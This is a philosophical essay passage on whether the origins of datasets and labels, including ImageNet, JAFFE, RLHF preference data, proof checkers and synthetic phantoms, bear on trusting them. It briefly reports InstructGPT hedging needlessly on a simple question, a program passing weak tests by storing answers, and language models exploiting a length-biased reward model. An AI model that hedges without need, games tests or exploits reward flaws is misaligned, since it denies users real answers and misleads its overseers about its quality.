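Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, argues that some facts about origins are relevant, and that the mistake lies in arguing from irrelevant ones. Origins are most clearly relevant when people defend a practice by pointing to how it came about. A democratic decision has authority because people voted for it, and Catholic clergy trace theirs through an unbroken line of bishops to the Apostles. A historian who finds that the vote was rigged or the line was broken directly undermines that authority.

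Dataset makers often ask users to trust ground truth because of how it was made. The makers of a medical dataset may tell users that experienced neurologists labelled the images, and ImageNet's makers said that people had verified the photographs. A team that gives such reasons can hardly dismiss every history of how its dataset was made as a fallacy. It is therefore relevant that ImageNet's published accuracy check covered only mammals and vehicles, although a later paper said it had covered everything.

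Such a history takes away one reason for trusting the labels. They may still be right, like the belief about the plane.

### Horses that draw gods

Srinivasan considers whether a more general argument is possible, one that would make any contingent belief doubtful. Her oldest example is the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and cattle. He meant that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human themselves. It doesn't follow that the gods look like anything else, but the remark does seem to count against the belief. Srinivasan thinks the best explanation would go like this:

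1. The belief came from a process that is indifferent to truth. We have no independent reason to think that the process tends to produce true beliefs about gods.
2. The same process could therefore easily have produced a false belief.
3. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the method behind it could not easily have led to a false one.
4. So the Greeks did not know what their gods looked like, even if they happened to be right.

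The third step is plausible. If you read the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right, you have a true belief, but you don't know the time. Srinivasan still thinks the argument fails, because the critic has to say which method produced the belief, and there is no neutral way to do that.

Her example is her own feminism. A critic says she is a feminist only because of her left-wing education, and that with a different education she would have believed the opposite. On this description, her method was to believe what her teachers believed, which is unsafe. She answers that her method was to reflect on the experiences of women, including her own, and that people who reach the opposite view use a different and worse method. The critic will object that she can call it worse only by assuming feminism is true. But the critic's description also begs the question, since it assumes she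 doesn't know what she claims to know.

Labels raise the same difficulty, because ImageNet's method for labeling Burmese cats has two accurate descriptions. It sounds unsafe when described as accepting whatever a few paid strangers clicked on, but fairly safe when described as having people read a definition and collecting their answers until enough of them agree.

Srinivasan's other objection is that the argument defeats itself. Philosophers' beliefs about knowledge also depend on their upbringing, and she notes that someone trained at Oxford in recent years is much more likely to accept the safety principle. If a contingent origin is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits the argument's own third step. The critic then can't give anyone a reason to accept the conclusion, though it may still be true. The failure of the general argument helps historians of machine learning, because it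 would also have discredited categories they use themselves, such as "bias", "labour" and "power", which have histories too.

### Good luck

The argument does help the critic, because anyone who claims to know something they would have denied after a different upbringing has to believe they were lucky in their upbringing. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck.

It is often harmless to believe that you were luckier than someone else in how you formed your beliefs. William Paley, who thought that living things showed signs of intelligent design, died four years before Charles Darwin was born. People born after Darwin can say they are luckier without being arrogant, because Paley would presumably have changed his mind if he had seen the evidence. Srinivasan doubts that she could similarly persuade a sincere Catholic theologian that homosexuality is permissible. She and the theologian may have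 the same evidence and be equally careful, yet each has to think that the other was unlucky. Srinivasan believes that she can be justified in thinking so. But this doesn't help people who have already lost confidence in a belief, since they would need that belief to show that they had been lucky.

Some disputes about labels are like the one with Paley, in that further evidence could settle them. If two people disagree about whether a crater on Mars is fresh, an earlier image of the same spot may settle it. But no further photograph of the woman asleep on the aeroplane would settle whether she is a snob. Anyone who defended that label as knowledge would have to think that ImageNet's makers happened to take their labels from a dictionary whose categories were right.

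### What a category does

Srinivasan also thinks that many genealogists never meant to argue about truth. They wanted to know which practices our concepts support, what sort of people they help create and whose power they strengthen. On her reading, Nietzsche cared less about whether Christian morality was true than about its effect on people he considered capable of greatness. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that the law on rape reflected men's experience. It presumed that rapists were violent strangers, but women are most often raped by men they know.

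Philosophers tend to reply that the harm comes from how people apply a concept, not from the concept itself. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, has argued that talk of human rights served to justify Western intervention and drew attention away from inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas answered that Moyn had confused the rights with fallible attempts to put them into practice. Srinivasan defends Moyn by arguing that the vocabulary of human rights succeeded partly because it had the effects Moyn describes.

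That defence requires a critic to show both that a category has certain effects and that those effects help explain why people kept it. The people on Chicago's heat list became more likely to be arrested, for example, but showing that the police kept the list for that reason would take separate evidence.

Srinivasan argues that if a genealogy can show how people made a concept powerful, it can also help others replace it. She calls this "worldmaking". When people say "sex worker" instead of "prostitute", it becomes natural to ask whether their labour rights are protected. But a new description changes little unless other people adopt it, including some who would lose by it. Hoffer reasonably proposed saying "surface observations" instead of "ground truth", but fifty years later Woodhouse was still asking for a change.

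The critic does not commit the genetic fallacy here, because they infer nothing about truth. But they do need some standard for telling good effects from bad ones.

### Can a history justify anything?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a genealogy could support a value as well as undermine one. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagined a small group of people who need more information about their surroundings than each can gather alone, so they pool what they know. If they told the truth only when it suited them, the pool would be unreliable, because lying is often more convenient. The group therefore does better if its members value truth for its own sake. Williams then used real history to show how particular forms of truthfulness developed, such as the ancient Greek demand for accuracy about the distant past.

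Koopman, in *Two uses of genealogy*, thinks that Williams came close to the genetic fallacy, because a practice may have developed just as Williams describes and still not be justified now. Koopman suspects that the justification comes entirely from the imaginary group, which he considers a thought experiment rather than a genealogy. In his view, Foucault avoided the fallacy by being less ambitious, using history to show which problems a practice had created and leaving later work to judge the practice. Foucault said his point was that "everything is dangerous, which is not exactly the same as bad".

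Queloz defends Williams by arguing that if a practice arose because it met a need we still have, we have some reason to keep it. He accepts that this works only if conditions have not changed too much, a difficulty he takes from Nicholas Smyth. Philip Kitcher had explained morality as a solution to problems in groups of 50 to 150 people who were likely to meet again. Smyth objected that modern societies are nothing like those groups, so we cannot learn from Kitcher's account what morality does today. Queloz calls this problem a continuity failure.

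According to Queloz, Williams avoids the fallacy because his imaginary group is a model of needs that people have in every society, including ours, rather than a picture of any particular period. Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, describes models of this kind as fictional and "quasi-historical". This answer clears Williams of the fallacy, but it also means that Koopman is largely right. If the model fits the present as well as the past, we could examine the need directly and leave out the history.

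Queloz is more persuasive about low motives. James Watson admitted that a desire for fame helped drive his search for the structure of DNA. That doesn't discredit the discovery, because he wanted to be famous for finding the truth. Queloz adds that the effect of a genealogy depends on what its audience expects. Someone who thinks truth is valuable only if it comes from a higher realm will be disappointed by every natural history of it, including Williams's.

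Hardt's defence of benchmarks is a vindication of this sort, and it faces the continuity problem. Sponsors still need to tell a real advance from a good demonstration, but a practice that met this need in 2012 may not meet it now that developers no longer train on the same data. An argument from need also doesn't justify any particular way of meeting the need. Williams showed at most that a society must have some form of truthfulness. Similarly, a hospital's need for reference answers is a reason to have some ground truth, but not a reason to prefer the one it has.

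### The missing norms

In the 1980s Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas, two philosophers in the tradition of critical theory, complained that Foucault criticised modern institutions without saying by what standard. *On possibilising genealogy* (Lorenzini 2020) sets out their case. Fraser valued Foucault's account of power but found "normative confusions" in his work, because he claimed to be neutral while plainly taking sides. She objected that he could not explain why anyone should resist domination rather than submit to it. Habermas added that Foucault's position defeats itself, because if claims to truth amount to no more than their effects of power, so do Foucault's own claims, and there is no reason to prefer them.

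Some of Foucault's defenders answer that he was consistently describing and never meant to judge. Koopman answers similarly but adds that anyone who uses Foucault's histories is free to bring in moral commitments from elsewhere. Others say that Foucault did have a standard, which was freedom or autonomy. Lorenzini finds all these answers too weak, because most of the defenders agree that genealogy opens up new possibilities but gives nobody a reason to act on them.

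Lorenzini proposes a third kind of genealogy, called possibilising. He points out that Foucault's histories of power are full of people who fought back, from the rebels of Normandy in 1639 to the women who resisted their doctors' treatment of hysteria. He argues that if they could refuse to live as the authorities wanted, we can too. He also claims that reading about them makes us part of a "we" that includes them, and that this commits us to carrying on their struggle in some form.

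The historical half of this is useful, because a claim of contingency needs evidence that an alternative was available, and the best evidence is a record of people who did otherwise. The commitment is harder to accept. Lorenzini considers whether neo-Nazis could write a possibilising genealogy of the defeated Nazis, and answers that they could not, because the "we" has to stay open to others and theirs excludes people from the start. That is a good moral reason to reject their history, but Lorenzini had it before he looked at any history, and Fraser could ask again where it came from. The speech researchers who resented DARPA's tests were also resisting a form of examination. Their story shows that there were other ways to judge a speech program, but it doesn't oblige anyone to take their side.

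Harcourt (2024), in *On critical genealogy*, would judge a genealogy by whether it helps to change ourselves and society "in a valuable way". He thus accepts that a standard is necessary, though we still have to say what is valuable. It would also be too generous as the only test, since Crawford and Paglen's sentence about JAFFE would still be mistaken even if it had led a company to withdraw a bad emotion detector.

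Fraser's complaint is less of a problem for critics of datasets than it was for Foucault. Few people need a theory of justice to object to a slur in a label scheme, or to a photograph of a child labelled "loser". Where the standard behind an objection is more controversial, the critic can state it.

### Labels and label schemes

Much of this disagreement comes from assuming that all genealogies examine the same kind of thing. In a typology first published in 2024, Ratcliffe sorts genealogies by what they examine and by whether they support or undermine it.

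| What the genealogy examines | Undermining | Supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Particular beliefs | Debunking | Vindicatory |
| The background framework that beliefs depend on | Problematising | Rationalising |

A background framework is whatever people have to take for granted before they can call a belief true or false. In what Ratcliffe calls a "rationalising" genealogy, someone looks back over the past uses of a concept and works out a rule that makes sense of them. A judge does much the same when choosing which earlier cases count as precedents for a new one.

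Ratcliffe disagrees with Koopman about whether a problematising genealogy is neutral. In Ratcliffe's view, it doesn't show which beliefs to give up, but it does undermine the impression that a framework could not be otherwise. This seems right, since Foucault didn't have to call prisons bad to make his readers less comfortable with them.

The distinction between beliefs and frameworks fits machine learning well. A label is like a belief because it can be wrong, as when someone records that an edible mushroom is poisonous. A label scheme is a framework, which can't be true or false but may be unfit for a purpose. Engineers measure a model's accuracy against the scheme's own labels, so even a score of 100 per cent isn't evidence that the scheme is good.

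Cohen and Nagel's successors usually define the genetic fallacy as judging whether a claim is true by its origin. A critic who says that a label scheme is unfit makes a different sort of claim, but the same caution applies, because a scheme can turn out to be useful or useless however carefully it was devised.

### An argument about scores

In machine learning, the strongest argument from origins is narrower than any of the philosophers' versions. Let X be what a model's user wants to know, such as whether a job applicant will work well in a team.

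1. Someone chose the label scheme for a reason unrelated to whether it tracks X.
2. Nothing since then has shown that it does track X.
3. So scores on the scheme are not yet evidence about X.

Historians can establish the first premise, using the sort of documents that survive for ImageNet and JAFFE. It matters because people usually give a published dataset the benefit of the doubt. They assume that competent makers chose the categories because the categories suited the purpose, and if that is so, the choice is itself some evidence. Write *T* for "the scheme tracks X" and *R* for the actual reason behind the choice. If *R* had nothing to do with *T*, then

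P(*T* | *R*) = P(*T*)

and the choice tells us nothing either way. A user who had been relying on the makers' judgement should become less confident. But the probability falls only to what it would have been if nobody had vouched for the scheme. An origin of this kind is no evidence that the scheme fails.

The second premise is about validity tests, which compare the labels with X using a method that doesn't depend on the labels. A historian can search for such a test and report that nobody seems to have done one, but further detail about the scheme's origin can't replace the test's result.

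A program's accuracy can depend heavily on whether its labels are correct. Suppose a version of the program that Kang criticised analyses applicants' voices to predict who will fit into a team. The developer labelled people as fitting in if they stayed in the job for two years, and the program's predictions match these labels for 90 people out of 100. A careful follow-up then finds that only 60 of the 100 labels are right about fit. In the best case, the program's ten mismatches all fall on people with wrong labels, so it is right about those ten and the 60 with correct labels, or 70 in total. In the worst case, all ten fall on people with correct labels, and the program is right about only 50, the number expected from tossing a coin.

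In general, if a program agrees with a yes-or-no label at rate *a*, and the label is right about X at rate *v*, then the program is right about X at a rate between

|*a* + *v* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *v*|

If *v* is 95 per cent, a program with a score of 90 per cent is right about X between 85 and 95 per cent of the time. If nobody knows anything about *v*, the program could be right about X anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the time, so its score is not yet evidence of how often it is right about X.

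This argument avoids the problem Srinivasan found in the general version. It doesn't undermine every belief with a contingent origin, so it doesn't undermine its own premises. The critic also doesn't have to decide how to describe the labeling method, because comparing the labels with X will show how well the method worked, however it is described.

Hardly any label in ImageNet has been through a formal validity study, but some can be tested informally by looking. Anyone who opens the "giraffe" folder can see that the pictures show giraffes. The second premise is therefore false for giraffes, and the argument doesn't cast doubt on that label, whatever the makers' reasons for including it. The premise is more likely to be true of categories that nobody can check by looking, such as "stranger", or a person's mood or fitness for a job.

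Whether a category's origin is a reason to doubt it also depends on what the category is used for. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet because they wanted to illustrate its nouns, which has little to do with finding the best design for an image classifier. But the main designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot, which uses different categories, so the origin of ImageNet's categories is no longer a reason to doubt the ranking. The same result does not justify using ImageNet to classify people as snobs or kleptomaniacs.

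The students' ratings of the JAFFE pictures in effect tested whether the pose labels match what viewers see, and most of the fear pictures failed. This was evidence against using the fear labels as a record of what viewers saw, which is a stronger conclusion than "not yet". An engineer could have reached it from the text file that came with the pictures, without knowing the dataset's history.

### If the test is passed

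Once a scheme has passed a good test for X, its origin is no longer a reason to doubt its scores as evidence about X, even if the scheme came from a dictionary, a budget or a guess. A critic who still cites the origin for that purpose commits the genetic fallacy.

When a category passes a test, the result applies only to the people, period and use that the test covered. Conditions change, as Smyth said of morality, and a scheme can stay the same while its meaning shifts, as happened with the Adult dataset's $50,000 threshold. Someone then has to repeat the test. The category's history may suggest what to check. For instance, a tester who knows that search engines supplied the most distinctive pictures of Bahamians would look for pictures of Bahamians in ordinary clothes.

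A category can be valid and still harm the people it is applied to. Suppose Chicago's heat list had correctly identified the people most likely to be shot. The police could still have frightened them, exposed them to their neighbours' suspicion and arrested them more often. A critic could object to these harms without appealing to the list's history.

The argument is least conclusive where nobody can say how to test the category. To find out whether "stayed two years" tracks fitting into a team, the developer needs some other way to recognise people who fit. Colleagues' opinions might do, but colleagues may like people who resemble them, and calling that a mistake already assumes a view of what fitting in means, which is Srinivasan's circle again. The developer can still truthfully report that the program agrees with the two-year label 90 per cent of the time, and this would be useful to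 an employer who wanted to know who was likely to stay.

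## Does the criticism apply to models trained on preferences, proofs and synthetic data?

Chatbot makers have the same problem as the developer who wanted to predict "fit", because nobody has an independent test of whether an answer is good. A language model first learns to predict text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large model trained only to predict text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, followed by text about internet gambling and plant breeders' rights.

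Companies therefore train such models further. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes three ways to do this. Developers can show the model examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, or reward it when its work passes an automatic check. Training on preferences got most of the attention in early 2023, and training with automatic checks is the newest of the three.

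### From playing strength to reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The recorded preferences are the ground truth for the reward model, whose scores are the standard for the language model.

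*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea that a number can represent how good something is. It starts with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to consider how probable a good or an evil is as well as how large. Jeremy Bentham argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey's work of 1931 made the idea quantitative. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person's preferences behave like a quantity to maximise. "Reward" came from experiments on how animals learn. The methods for maximising it came largely from control engineering, where success is usually well defined, for example as using the least energy.

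According to Lambert and colleagues, RLHF inherited assumptions from each of these fields, including that all preferences can be measured and that a higher reward means better behaviour. Some economists dispute the first assumption. Albert Hirschman, for instance, pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish they didn't want cigarettes.

Some parts of this history are better supported than others. Engineers certainly took their training algorithms from earlier work on control and games. It is harder to say what influence the *Port-Royal Logic* had on reward models, and recording which of two answers a person picked doesn't require agreeing with Bentham.

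The formula in most reward models has a clearer line of descent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 was studying tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else. He gave each player a number called a *Spielstärke*, or playing strength. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the model in 1952. In RLHF the players are answers, and the strengths are rewards. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

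P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If people choose answers A and B equally often, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is zero. If they choose A 60 per cent of the time, the gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, and at 90 per cent it is about 2.2. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the predicted split unchanged, because the split depends only on the gap. The rewards therefore show which answer people preferred, but not whether either was good.

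The procedure is older than its present purpose, as Nietzsche argued about punishment. That doesn't count against it, but there are reasons to check how well it fits. The formula puts all the players in a single order of strength, so it can't describe rock-paper-scissors. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people's preferences can also go in a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons. A reader might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A because it is shorter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) answers that the formula is only a convenient local approximation, not a claim that human values are a single number. This is a fair defence, but developers still have to find out where the approximation fails.

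### Sixty to forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 60 choose A. They may all have been mildly unsure, each with a 60 per cent chance of picking A, or 60 of them may always pick A and the other 40 always pick B. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, but giving everyone A disappoints nobody much in the first case and gives 40 per cent of people an answer they firmly reject in the second.

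Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but seriously harms those who need the money.

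They also proved that when a reward model's data mixes such groups and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of voters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. B scores 70% and A scores 60%, so the model ranks B first even though most annotators prefer A.

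| Answer | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (to B) | 60% (to C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (to A) | 100% (to C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (to A) | 0% (to B) | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. Without C, A would win. Hardt found the same kind of instability in benchmarks that combine several tests.

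This result isn't obviously bad, since B is nobody's last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count favours such compromises and smooths over sharp disagreement. But developers who use the standard method have adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing, much as engineers who reported only accuracy had chosen to count every mistake equally. Annotators who noticed this would have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

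### Forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of where OpenAI's preference data came from. To turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 per cent each) and American (17 per cent).

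OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, much as Liu's team had produced agreement about salient objects by discarding photographs. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had just one person judge most of the comparisons, so the data rarely shows where the contractors disagreed.

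*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that choices between pairs can't reveal hidden groups of annotators, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, but the training method then broke each ranking into pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine) and dropped the ties. As with the JAFFE ratings, people gave more information than the standard method used.

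The instructions for judging responses also changed between training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because "this is what we really care about".

The instructions given to contractors can help explain a model's habits. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Its developers suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility. If so, the fault lay in the instructions, and different contractors following them would not have fixed it.

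OpenAI also tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the contractors who produced its training data. It hired others who had not gone through the screening or produced any of that data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. This is good evidence that the preferences were not peculiar to the first group, but both groups came from the same two suppliers. By contrast, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a project with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as showing that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context.

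Ouyang and colleagues examined where their labels came from. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", they name the contractors, themselves and the customers who wrote most of the prompts. Those customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. The researchers deny that the result represents "human values" in any broader sense. Anyone who now calls such a model "aligned with human preferences" without saying whose leaves out information that the researchers reported.

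Training practice has since become more varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, other AI models and automatic checkers as sources of preference labels alongside ordinary annotators. Lambert writes that preference training is now largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers increasingly reward models for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them.

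### What a proof checker settles

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of such a task. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a small core program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, even if many experts find it convincing.

Suppose a mathematician uses an AI model to write a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof might run to millions of lines, far more than anyone could read, but Lean could still check that every step was valid without relying on an annotator's opinion.

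People would still have to decide what the proof had proved. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Someone who forgot the exception would have written a false statement, which nobody could prove. A mistake would be harder to catch if it limited the statement to zeros with real part above 1. The function has no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept an easy proof of it. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these would be far shorter than the proof.

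People chose Lean's axioms too. Many Lean proofs assume that every statement is either true or not true, which some mathematicians refuse to take for granted. But Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so this choice is much easier to recover than the reason for the $50,000 threshold in the Adult dataset.

Högberg and colleagues hold that every ground truth is constructed. They discuss measurements, experts, crowds and synthetic data, but not proof checkers such as Lean. They could rightly reply that people chose the statement, the axioms and the task, but Lean is still a strong counterexample to their step from "constructed" to "subjective". Once the statement and axioms are fixed, a proof is either valid or not, whatever the team's tastes and interests. A critic can object to the choice of theorem, but a history of Lean could hardly give anyone a reason to doubt a proof that independent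 checkers had accepted.

Most automatic checkers are weaker than Lean. Programming tasks often come with tests, and a program passes if it produces the right output for each one. If someone asks for a program that can sort any list but tests it on only three lists, a program that only stores those three answers will pass. The person who writes the tests therefore decides what counts as sorting, and may choose a poor standard.

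The choice of task may matter more than either problem. A developer can automatically reward a model for a valid proof, but not for picking a theorem worth proving or for comforting a grieving customer. That gives developers a reason to concentrate on what they can check. Koch and Peterson complained that researchers did the same with benchmarks.

### Known truths

Developers can also avoid annotators by making the data themselves. In *Digital Phantoms in Medical Research*, Högberg and Winter (2026) studied 40 articles on digital phantoms, which are computer models of the human body that researchers use to test equipment and train programs. An early example, from 1974, represents the head as ten ellipses in shades of grey. Whoever builds a phantom decides what tissue goes where, and so knows the right answer at every point, which is impossible with a living patient. In the articles, researchers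 call this a "known truth". One team described digital phantoms as the only way to get a real ground truth for a type of MRI scan that tracks the movement of water.

Högberg and Winter see a change in what researchers value, from real patients' data to data that researchers can control. They describe the resulting "perfect ground truth" as manufactured rather than discovered. That is accurate, but researchers need a manufactured answer to test whether a program can recover what went into a picture. The agricultural researchers in Texas who painted plywood panels for an aircraft's scanner had much the same idea. A program that fails on a simple phantom is unlikely to cope with a patient, but success is weaker evidence because patients may differ from the phantom in ways nobody simulated.

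The history of a phantom is useful here because it suggests where to look for those differences, and therefore which patients to include in the next test. The designers of one model torso worked from the body of a dead man and made the female version by adding breasts. Their later library contained 58 bodies, 35 male and 23 female. Other researchers have often based brain phantoms on one person or a few people they considered typical, and some admit that the results may not apply to children, older adults or people with neurological disorders.

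Many synthetic datasets combine real and artificial data. Högberg and colleagues mention a study in which researchers inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans, so they knew where each nodule was. In other projects, a model generates new images from old ones, and nobody knows in advance what the new images show. Researchers then ask experts to interpret them, so annotators are needed again. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) points out that such data can be either more or less faithful to reality than the data it came from, depending on the original sample and on whether the assumptions used to extend it are correct.

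The only way to find out is to test the program on real cases, and the results can be disappointing even when the training data was not synthetic. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of public MRI data in which undocumented processing had made the task easier. Performance fell by 47 per cent on newly collected scans.

### Models as judges

Language models can supply labels as well as data. A developer asks a model which of two answers is better, sometimes giving it a list of criteria for that question. This is cheaper than hiring people to choose. The obvious check is to measure how often the model's choices match human choices.

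InstructGPT's reward model was a simple judge of this sort. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, such models matched 72.4 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent of those made by other contractors. The contractors matched one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so by this measure the models were nearly as good as another contractor. Lambert and colleagues report agreement of roughly 60 to 75 per cent across several projects from 2020 to 2022. Current judges may well do better, but no judge can agree with everyone when people disagree this much.

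A judge should also be less decisive where people are divided. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this, since a 60–40 split produces a smaller gap in scores than a unanimous vote. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. One of these models was trained on combined labels, which may be part of the reason, because a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote if a team records only the majority's choice.

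A rate of agreement also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers in 73 cases out of 100. A judge that always picks the longer one agrees with them 73 per cent of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another. If a contractor's mistakes are random, they partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The judge's mistakes all favour longer answers, so a language model trained on its judgments will learn to write at length. Researchers know that training can exploit a reward model's faults like this, and OpenAI penalised InstructGPT for drifting too far from an earlier version partly to limit the damage. Hardt warns of another systematic mistake, that model judges favour output like their own.

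A model judge has a history too, since its developers may have trained it on people's preferences. A historian can read the instructions OpenAI gave its contractors in 2022, and a judge's list of criteria if someone keeps it. But how the judge applies those criteria depends on its earlier training. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

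## Has genealogical criticism changed technical work?

Philip Agre tried to reform AI by questioning its inherited categories more than thirty years before reward models drew criticism. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988. In the chapter *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls spending his first years there failing to find an original thesis topic. Every topic he tried, such as how a program might learn a concept, led back to a few technical solutions that others had already published. He later decided that those solutions had seemed inevitable only because he could not see that the ideas behind them could have been different.

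### Plans

AI researchers of the time assumed that people and robots act by making a plan and then carrying it out. Agre traces much of this assumption to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order of a series of operations, but they and their readers usually meant something much narrower, a list of symbols that works like a computer program.

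Agre argues that this ambiguity protected the idea of plans from criticism. When a critic said that people don't run programs in their heads, researchers took this as a denial that human behaviour has any order. Because "plan" could cover any alternative, it was hard even to state one.

In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and his fellow student David Chapman blame the same book for the word "execution". Someone who executes an order has little room for judgement, and they suspect that the word made it seem natural for a clever planner to write instructions for a stupid executor. Suppose you are going to another room to fetch a pen. The door may be closed, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside it. A stupid executor can cope with either only if the planner foresaw it. Agre and Chapman propose dropping "execution" and saying that people "use" plans, much as they use spoken directions,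 which they have to interpret as they go.

They only suspect that the word had an influence, which would be hard to prove. The argument about the pen doesn't depend on it.

### Pengi

Agre and Chapman (1987) had already described their alternative in *Pengi*, a paper named after their program. Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A conventional program would have given each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and kept a model of where everything was. Pengi instead tracked things by their role in what it was doing. One of its categories was "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which could apply to different bees at different times.

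In one situation, no ice cube is in line with the bee. The penguin has to kick one cube sideways so that it hits a second cube and stops in line with the bee, then walk round and kick it again. A planner would write this out as four steps and hand them to an executor. Pengi instead worked out what to do at every moment, taking into account what might happen next, so it had no plan to repair if the bee moved.

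The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected that a program of this kind would need to be impossibly large, because it needs a response to every possible combination of sensor readings. With *n* yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 sensors give more than a billion. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered that most differences between situations don't matter. He spent a day writing a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. The 45 blocks in his example can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, but the program's decision-making part was a circuit of only 152 logic gates. When the program had to dig out a block, it moved whatever was on top without checking what it was.

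This is a good answer to Ginsberg. It is less clear that Pengi beat the planners, because Chapman only asserts that no planner could survive in Pengi's game. He also concedes that Pengi could play only that game, did not improve with practice, and could not cope with some kinds of new situations.

Agre and Chapman built an alternative to planning, whereas historians usually look for alternatives in archives. Their program showed that software could act sensibly in a fast-moving game without a plan, but it did not show that anyone could have written such a program in 1960.

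### What Agre took from Foucault

The book that helped Agre most was Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, which uses Foucault's earlier method rather than genealogy. Agre took from it the advice to ask whether two opposing schools of thought belong to a single system of ideas, and then how that system arose, instead of trying to pick the winner. He applied this to the behaviourists, who refused to discuss the mind, and the psychologists and AI researchers who had rebelled against them. Foucault had treated the quarrel between supporters of the Auburn and Philadelphia prisons in much the same way.

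Agre says he could follow this book when he couldn't follow others because its structural style was close to the technical thinking he was used to. He had been trying to read philosophy as a specification for a machine.

He traces the history of AI to wartime devices such as gun trackers, which engineers could describe as pursuing goals, and further back to Descartes. He avoids the cruder claim that the army dictated the theories. A private foundation set up to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and DARPA paid him later. He writes that he spent many months of that time reading philosophy and literary theory alongside his technical work.

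### No clean break

Agre wanted engineers to examine the history and language of their field as part of building things, an approach he called critical technical practice. By 1997 he left it to others to judge how far he had succeeded, but he no longer thought that anyone could break completely with the field's existing methods. Pengi, the game-playing program he had built with Chapman, had helped change his mind. It had an overhead view of the whole game, like the view in most researchers' diagrams. The program had no body and so no particular place in its world, which meant that anything on the screen might matter at any time. It could keep track of an object only by following it continuously across the screen. He and Chapman had reproduced, in a subtler form, the confusion between a thing and its representation that they had criticized in other people's programs.

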